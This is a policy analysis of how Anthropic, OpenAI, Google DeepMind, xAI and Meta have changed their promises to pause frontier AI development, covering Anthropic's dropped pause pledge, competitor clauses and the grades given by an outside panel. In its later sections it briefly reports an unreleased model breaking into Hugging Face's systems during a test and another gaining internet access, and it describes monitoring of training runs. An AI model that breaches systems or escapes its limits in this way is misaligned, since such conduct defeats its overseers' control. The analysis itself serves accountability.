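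Stopping alone may also do little good. If a careful company halts and its competitors do not, customers and researchers may move to firms with weaker safeguards. The careful company would then have less money for safety research and less influence over industry practice, and its competitors would still develop the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, partly for similar reasons.

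The last argument is that a softer consequence than an automatic halt might produce more candid reports. People who test a model know that an unfavourable result could stop the company's most important product. If it would trigger a halt automatically, they may come under pressure to interpret the evidence generously or to avoid looking for it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment.

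Because a company may get its rules wrong, it is justified in keeping a right to amend them, as long as it gives its reasons before it uses the new rule. The same risk of error justifies leaving some safeguards unspecified while the research is immature. It doesn't justify leaving a standard such as "sufficiently minimized" undefined, because a company can't discover that it set a standard at the wrong level if it never set a level.

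The argument about rivals supports only narrow competitor clauses. It works best for Google DeepMind's security clause when a comparable model is free to download, and worst for loss of control, where every additional risky model may add to the danger. It also depends on the company being right about its rivals, and on those rivals not using the same argument about the company. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so stricter safeguards can also benefit the company. The argument is weaker still for Meta's uniqueness test, because the test excuses a model whenever a comparable one exists and doesn't require Meta to announce that it is relying on the exception.

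The argument about honesty partly supports the executive override. Advisers may write more frankly if their report does not automatically cancel a launch and the CEO has to take responsibility for ignoring it. But that responsibility means little if nobody outside the company learns about the decision, so for the argument to apply, OpenAI would have to publish the advice it rejected, or at least disclose that it rejected it. The same argument counts against vague standards, which make it easier to report a bad result as an acceptable one.

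None of the three arguments supports writing that a company "may" stop when it could write that it "will, unless" certain conditions are met. A company that wants the option to continue when a rival is close behind can write that exception explicitly, as OpenAI did, and outsiders can check whether the conditions are met. If it says only that it may stop, it can also continue for other reasons, such as having already announced a launch date.

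## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, which for more than two years included a prominent promise to pause. The company withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer would do little good while others carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the framework's rewrite, added that the prospect of a pause made it harder for Anthropic's staff to assess their own models honestly. His argument is the stronger of the two, although it could have led to a different remedy.

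### The promise from 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time". Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to provide the safeguards their level required. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the British government's approach, says that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the pause commitment was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

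Version 1.0 had a very narrow exception. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

Anthropic widened this exception into the competitor clause in version 2.0 (October 2024). The new clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote, no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. On the first page of text in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

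The company also made smaller changes to what it would have to do before continuing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal one. That may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it, since it put ASL-3 protections into effect the same month.

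### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's unilateral commitments are modest. It promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters on requests and answers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security controls. For models that could sabotage important work, it promises to report on what they can do and how it monitors them. If its models start to speed up AI research dramatically, it promises to take on projects such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats.

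The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. Once a model reaches the AI research threshold, its developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require RAND's security level 4. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations, including some it had previously presented as its own obligations.

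The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable, and says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it is falling short. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). This is a good start, though Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

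The last new element is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some that it uses only internally. In it, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it must also compare its models with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

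These checks are useful and much more visible than a footnote. They also give Anthropic a procedure for continuing while it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world. The Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed, makes no such exception.

### When does Anthropic still promise to delay?

The latest version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. It has the same two promises to delay as version 3.0, and both depend on competitors.

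| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay until its own protection is at least as good overall |
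| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| It is in a close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay |

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help people make biological weapons would not trigger either promise unless it also crossed that threshold.

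The threshold has changed since version 3.0. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the speed means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year's improvements were equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, two years' improvements in one year would be equivalent to using about 81 times as much (9 × 9).

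In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count it as dramatic acceleration if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other things slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that Anthropic could have very powerful research tools, short of a full replacement for its staff, without triggering either promise to delay.

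The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be promising a delay of about three months at most, even if it hadn't fixed the problem by then. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its starting point. Under version 2.2, it started with strict safeguards and could lower them only with evidence of a careless rival. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and has to do more only if there is evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Unclear evidence therefore favours continuing, where it used to favour stopping. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in, so this change could matter more than anything else in the table.

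Outside these situations, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It first addressed the point in version 3.1, and its policy page described the change as a clarification that it remained free to pause (Anthropic, 2026). Any company is free to pause, so this adds little. Anthropic's chief executive went a little further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition is much more extreme than inadequate safeguards on one model, and it is not in the policy.

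### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's official explanation is that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He gives his own views, which differ from the company's explanation in one important respect: he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. In his view, some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as a chance to overtake them.

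Anthropic's second promise to delay is a form of "we will be careful if you are". Such promises could help all the companies to stop if each would stop as long as the others did, but they will rarely take effect if some companies want to race regardless. Karnofsky considers both the benefits and the downsides of the promises about competitors "pretty low".

The argument that a pause would put Anthropic out of the race also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped for several years would almost certainly fall behind, but a pause of a few weeks might set it back very little. A company worried about long pauses could therefore promise short ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic did delay its next frontier model by six weeks in late 2026.

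Version 2.2 already dealt with careless rivals through the competitor clause, so Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the clause if it ever needed to. Karnofsky considered this and thought it wouldn't obviously have been wrong. But he worried that staff would be working from two incompatible plans, the old list of required safeguards and the new list of achievable goals. He also expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop a promise once it became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy early and on principle, though many critics drew the same lesson from the revision.

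Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade governments to act, and he has some evidence for this. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation, where a company can't make a convincing case either way, a "grey zone", and he thinks a company that paused in it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

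That is a good reason to doubt that a pause would work as an alarm, but it doesn't show that continuing is safe. The old promise was supposed to keep a company from going ahead when it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate, and a company in the grey zone can't show that. Also, no one has seen how governments would react if a leading developer paused for a long time and gave up a lot to do so. Williams and Freund think such a pause could have prompted action on the collective problem.

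### Did the promise make danger harder to admit?

Karnofsky's other main argument comes from his experience inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. As people generally understood the policy, Anthropic would then have to protect its models against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

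An employee who declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore badly damage the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This admission is more credible because it is uncomfortable for a company to have in public. Some supporting evidence comes from 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Pressure from above can do the most harm when assessments are subjective, though the pressure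 was presumably lower here than at the later thresholds, because crossing this one required a detailed safety argument rather than a years-long pause.

A company can reduce this pressure by making the consequence of a bad result milder, as Anthropic did, or by giving the decision to someone who doesn't suffer from the consequence. An outside body with access to the evidence could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations do this, and Karnofsky adds that it would be hard to find reviewers with no ties to the company. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could do more to support the creation of such organisations. The policy currently requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, although since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one.

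Anthropic hasn't removed the pressure completely either, because any promise that restricts a company gives it some reason to find that the restriction doesn't apply. Calling a model "highly capable" can still lead to a delay, an outside review and several expensive projects.

### Could Anthropic have kept the promise?

Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic could not have met the hardest security requirements quickly. He cites RAND's statement that the highest of its five security levels was not yet achievable. The old policy never clearly defined the safeguards for its higher levels, so Anthropic could have set easier ones and kept the promise to pause. But that would only have hidden the problem, since easier safeguards might not have stopped the attackers the company was worried about.

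This is a stronger argument against making the promise than for anything Anthropic did later. In a reply to Karnofsky, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes that he had repeatedly told people at Anthropic that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable. He had predicted that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He says almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this. Karnofsky says he too had thought such security unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. But when he was promoting these policies, he thought it was still worth starting from a shared view of what was desirable and working out the rest later.

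Karnofsky's positive case for the new policy is that people work harder towards a goal they might reach. He says he runs a faster 5K when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. His best example is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks for weapons-related requests, which needed help from many teams with other priorities. He believes the company would not have achieved it without something very much like the scaling policy. He sees more mixed results for security, where he worries that the policy drew attention to a few prominent measures at the expense of many small, necessary ones.

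However, Anthropic developed the jailbreak protections under the old policy, when missing the standard could have stopped a release. Karnofsky thinks people were motivated mostly by knowing that the goal was public and had the leadership's support. If so, the Roadmap should work about as well. We can't tell from one success how much of the effort came from fear of embarrassment and how much from the threat of a halt, and Karnofsky accepts that this is an open question.

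### Did Anthropic mislead people about how firm it was?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky regrets that people treated it as a "sacred cow". But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

The evidence for that impression is strong. Habryka writes that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the most detailed critical account, reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not reading the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy was clear about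 where the lines were, not that the lines would never move. Mowshowitz finds this explanation unconvincing, and it is hard to disagree on a plain reading of the exchange.

Drake Thomas, another employee, is more frank. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that much of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3 reflects. Thomas calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism, and includes himself in that criticism.

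That impression matters most because people acted on it. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate strictly. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but replied that the company had intended to make strict rules more likely by showing that they worked. The recruitment claim is therefore fairly well supported, but nobody has shown that the promise delayed any law.

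Jared Kaplan of Anthropic played down the change, telling TIME in a remark Mowshowitz quotes that the company was not making "any kind of U-turn". That is hard to reconcile with the view of Karnofsky, who describes the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause as the biggest change in version 3.

### What is left of if-then commitments?

Mowshowitz concludes much more broadly from Anthropic's decision that such commitments do not work and that "the experiment is over". Many people in AI safety had accepted rapid development on the understanding that companies would slow down if tests showed that a model was dangerous. Organisations such as METR developed tests that could show this, but Anthropic, widely seen as the most safety-conscious of the leading developers, gave up its commitment to act on such results by pausing.

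Thomas sees the same outcome as a partial success. One purpose of trying these rules voluntarily was to find their flaws before governments copied them into law. The trial showed that specifying sensible thresholds years in advance is extremely hard, and because the rules were voluntary, no country is stuck with a bad one.

The record supports a narrower conclusion than Mowshowitz's. Anthropic did follow an if-then rule in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models had reached a dangerous level. It put the required safeguards in place, but these were safeguards it was able to build. The later rules failed because they required safeguards Anthropic could not build, so it could comply only by pausing for a long time. If-then commitments can therefore make a company do expensive work, but Anthropic's example gives little reason to expect a company to stop for years because of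 a promise it can rewrite.

Dropping the old thresholds may have removed a useful safeguard. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes from TIME, liked the new emphasis on public risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A Risk Report can describe each small increase accurately without anyone having to decide whether the total is too high.

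### Is an honest weak promise worth more than a strong one?

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it more closely. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

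They also value the reports on internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release, and they note that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. But they still have serious objections:

- Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A report admitting to high risk would not cause the same outcry as a broken promise to pause.
- Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the reports and goals that came with it.
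- If the real problem is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.
- It could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability.
- Most of the new information comes from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic has since addressed the regulation point. In November 2026, Amodei outlined possible legislation that includes independent testing and limits on the speed of AI development. Trust has been slower to recover, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community that same month.

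Whether honesty makes up for the weaker promise depends on who was relying on the strong one. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that Anthropic would pause. To someone who knew this, the promise was worth only a little, so losing it is a small loss. But a government that put off regulation because it expected companies to stop, or an engineer who joined for the same reason, would have been better off knowing the truth. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises, but he thanks the company for saying so in advance.

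A strong promise can also do some good even when its maker is likely to break it, because breaking it is embarrassing. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was what enforced the promise. Mowshowitz has the better argument, because if a company can loosen a promise whenever it has good reasons, and also decides which reasons are good, outsiders can't rely on the promise when it matters most. The same problem applies to the Roadmap, which depends on embarrassment even more than the old policy did.

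Williams and Freund's three options also leave out a smaller promise that is still firm. Anthropic could commit to stop for, say, 30 days whenever a model crosses a threshold before the recommended safeguards are ready, and to publish its evidence and reasons before going on. Anthropic would be unlikely to lose its position in the race over a month's delay, so it would have less reason to deny that a model had crossed the threshold. The delay would also give outsiders time to object before the decision was final.

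## Have other companies weakened their commitments?

Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause and defended the decision at length. Other companies have mostly explained their changes less fully, so readers have to compare the old and new texts clause by clause. The thresholds in newer frameworks cover more dangers but often describe them less exactly. Nearly every change to the promises to halt has weakened them.

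| Company | Texts compared | Thresholds | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Versions 2.0 (February 2025) and 3.0 (September 2025); version 3.1 followed in April 2026 | More dangers covered, but vaguer on AI research and cyberattacks | Looser than in the first version, of May 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 and April 2025; the company announced a rewrite in August 2026 | Fewer dangers covered, with a vaguer test for release | Looser, because of a competitor clause |
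| xAI | Draft of February 2025 and framework of August 2025; latest revision June 2026 | Mixed: two actual limits, but stricter-looking examples dropped | Looser |
| Meta | 2025 framework and its successor of April 2026 | Firmer | Looser, according to the Future of Life Institute's panel |
| Microsoft | 2025 and 2026 | More dangers covered, still in words | Unchanged |
| Amazon | February 2025 | No known revision | No known revision |

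The entry for Amazon is tentative because METR's list of published policies can miss revisions. The list gives no revision date for Amazon's framework, but it also gives none for Meta's, even though Meta updated its framework in July 2025.

### Google DeepMind's missing numbers

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and it gave a doubling of the pace of progress ("2x") as an example of what would count. Version 3.0 dropped the figure, so Google DeepMind could more easily dispute that a model that made research two and a half times as fast had crossed the threshold.

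Version 2.0 also had two thresholds for cyberattacks, one for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations and one for models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 merged them into a single threshold, based on whether the model's help causes additional expected harm at severe scale. A model that could break into small firms on its own would have crossed the old automation threshold, but now Google DeepMind first has to judge whether the total harm would be severe.

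There is a case for both changes, because nobody has a good way to measure the pace of AI research, and expected harm is closer to what people care about than the cost of an attack. But Google DeepMind removed the numbers without replacing them with better ones. The Future of Life Institute describes the thresholds in version 3.1 as "qualitative throughout", so the April 2026 revision didn't restore the numbers, though the institute credits the company with covering manipulation, misalignment and models used only internally.

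Version 3.0 also introduced the competitor clause on security against theft. The clause is narrower and easier to check than the disclaimer in version 2.0, which applied to Google DeepMind's protocols in general, so the change is not clearly a loosening.

Google DeepMind had already weakened its promise to halt. In the first version of its framework, the company wrote that it "would" put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. By version 2.0, it wrote only that its response plan "may involve" a hold. The institute's panel concluded that Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions. That slightly overstates the change, since even the first version let the company add protocols instead of stopping.

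### OpenAI's first rewrite

Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each model low, medium, high or critical on each danger, with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises these rules as limiting deployment or development according to risk level.

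In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it "remains committed" to its summit pledges, including those from Seoul. It replaced its safety framework two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model.

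That summary overstates the change. The old limit applied to the risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could always have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. The competitor clause also has conditions. Still, the 2023 limit had no exception for competitors, so the new text is clearly looser on that point.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the update introduces "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing a risk. This is partly fair, because the newer text describes in more detail what good safeguards should achieve. But the old framework described what medium risk looked like for each danger, so a critic could compare a model with the description. A critic can't make the same comparison with the new standard, "sufficiently minimized."

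OpenAI also reduced the number of dangers that could stop a release. The 2023 framework had levels for persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version added a category for AI self-improvement, but it has no thresholds for persuasion, and it moved long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. A danger without a threshold can't trigger a halt, though OpenAI could have good reasons to concentrate on fewer dangers.

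The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept a strong rule for Critical, its highest level, where the institute's evidence sheets list "development halts" as the required response. OpenAI's promise on the most dangerous models therefore remained firmer than Google DeepMind's, at least when no competitor had released such a model first.

### One word at xAI, one new route at Meta

xAI's draft of February 2025 covered the possibility that keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. In that case, xAI "would" temporarily shut the system down. By August the company "may" do so.

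Scientific uncertainty can't explain this change. The condition already let xAI decide whether the increase in risk was both material and unjustifiable. With the new verb, xAI can keep the system running even if it decides that the increase was both. In xAI's defence, the earlier text was only a draft, so the company weakened a proposal rather than an adopted policy.

Meta's changes are more mixed. Its 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, keeps that test but also treats a model as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to such a scenario, whether or not another model could do the same. Meta also added loss of control as a risk area, which it tests in two steps. It checks for the minimum abilities a scenario requires, then uses harder and more realistic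 tasks.

These are improvements, although the new route matters most for theft and loss of control, which can happen before release. Misuse mostly begins when people get access to the model, and the uniqueness test still applies at that point.

There is less evidence that Meta weakened its promise to halt than there is for the other companies. The institute reports that Meta "backslided on pause commitments", but its summary doesn't quote the sentences that changed.

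### What the Future of Life Institute found

In July 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, and that some of them cited what competitors do. Axios points out that the panel includes several researchers and advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. But anyone can check the finding against the published texts, and the comparisons above support it well for OpenAI and reasonably well for Google DeepMind.

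The panel is concerned that these exceptions reinforce each other. It says that under the shared position, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

Meanwhile, some of the same companies have become more willing to discuss pausing together. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of this support is conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that each can verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The proposals may be useful in negotiations, but they don't replace a promise that a company can keep on its own.

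The panel's grades for safety frameworks were:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no framework, yet they scored only one step below xAI. The institute gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. It graded xAI on its August 2025 framework, although xAI had published a newer version that December.

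### Why did Anthropic's grade go up?

Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ in the previous edition to B-, even though the company withdrew the industry's best-known pause promise between the two editions. The most likely explanation is that the grade covers much more than pausing. Reviewers consider how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

The panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, praising its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling. Reviewers also liked its Responsible Scaling Officer, its third-party checks on whether the company follows its procedures, and the outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports in the same rewrite that removed its promise to pause, so the panel had reasons both to raise and to lower its grade.

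Averaging may also help explain why Anthropic's grade rose despite the criticism. The institute attributes the harshest comment, that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", to one reviewer. On its scale, C+ is worth 2.3 points, B- 2.7 and B+ 3.3. If five reviewers had all given Anthropic a C+ in this domain the previous time, and two of them moved up to B+ while the other three didn't change their grade, the average would be 2.7, or B-. A reviewer who was dismayed by the retreat could have left the grade unchanged, or even lowered it a little, without stopping the rise.

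Anthropic's framework can therefore earn a better grade even if its promise to stop has become weaker. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the weakening of its commitment to pause.

### OpenAI's second rewrite

OpenAI has since moved in the other direction, at least in how it says it trains its models. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, it announced that it would revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to models approaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

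OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its old framework before rewriting the rules. Astra was the first model to get that rating, the highest on the scale, which OpenAI published in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Changing the rules just as a model reaches the top of the scale looks suspicious, but a company trying to escape its own threshold would more likely have redefined it before giving the rating.

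OpenAI says it made the revision because developing and testing models internally has become riskier (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

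Under a new rule, if the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default when in doubt is therefore to pause, as it is in SaferAI's checklist. However, the rule applies only to the activity that set off the alarm, and doesn't cover pausing a whole model because its safeguards are too weak.

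OpenAI went further on 28 September, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

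The review before internal use is an important addition because staff can give a model access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and internal messages, so it can do damage long before its public release. OpenAI now tests whether the model gets around security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model tends to behave. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended evaluating these risks before broad internal use.

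These changes make OpenAI's halting rules firmer during training, where they used to be weakest, but do less to make its thresholds concrete. OpenAI promises to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but outsiders can't infer from this what evidence would lead to the order. 日本時事新聞 also reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, which is weaker than having to approve them.

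A description of current practice is also easier to change than a formal framework. As recently as May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The revision will be a clear improvement if OpenAI adds the new reviews to the framework, keeps the rule about halting development at the Critical level, and removes the competitor clause.

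### Corrections or retreats?

A company may have an innocent reason for loosening its framework. It may be correcting a badly set threshold, or simplifying the public document without changing what staff do. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. If so, frequent revision is normal, and some revisions will remove provisions that didn't work.

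But correcting mistakes should make some promises stricter. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have all changed what their frameworks say about halting, and if the institute is right about Meta, all five loosened it. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of five loosenings would be about 3% (0.5^5). That figure overstates the evidence, because the companies watch one another and may have reacted to the same pressures. OpenAI's new training rules are also evidence for error correction. Even so, the pattern fits commercial pressure better than the correction of random errors.

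Changes to the thresholds are harder to judge, because a better threshold can look weaker on paper. A company that drops a bad measure could show that it is correcting a mistake by explaining what was wrong with the measure and replacing it with one that outsiders can also test. Meta's broader definition of a critical model counts as a correction because it covers cases the old one missed. Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" does not, because the company deleted the number and kept only the words around it.

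A more convincing test would apply both the old and the new rules to the same model. Listed companies often restate the previous year's figures when they change an accounting method, so that investors can tell a real improvement from a change in the rules. An AI company could likewise report, for the first few models after a revision, whether each would have crossed the old threshold and what the old framework would have required. If the old and new frameworks never gave different results, the revision was probably harmless. If a model crossed only the old threshold, outsiders would know which decision the revision had affected.

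A company's claim that its practice hasn't changed needs evidence from inside the company. An auditor could compare the internal procedures from before and after the revision to check whether staff still have to stop in the same circumstances. Without such evidence, the claim is hard to believe when the company has weakened a promise to halt, because a company that still intends to halt loses little by keeping the promise in writing. It may have softened the wording only to avoid legal liability for breaking a firm promise, but the softer wording would still let it change its plans later without telling anyone.

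## Have companies stopped when safeguards fell short?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some frontier work in 2026, for days or weeks at a time, and both said they needed better safeguards. In most cases executives chose to stop. Only OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August followed fairly directly from a threshold the company had already published.

| Company and date (2026) | What stopped | How long | What prompted it | Did a published threshold require it? |
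|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Not stated | Failures its tests had missed | No |
| OpenAI, July–August | Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Probably not |
| OpenAI, August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Until staff moved it somewhere safer | Signs that Astra was at the Critical level | Largely |
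| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Arguably |
| Anthropic, November | General access to Mythos 5.2 | Continuing | The model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology | Partly |
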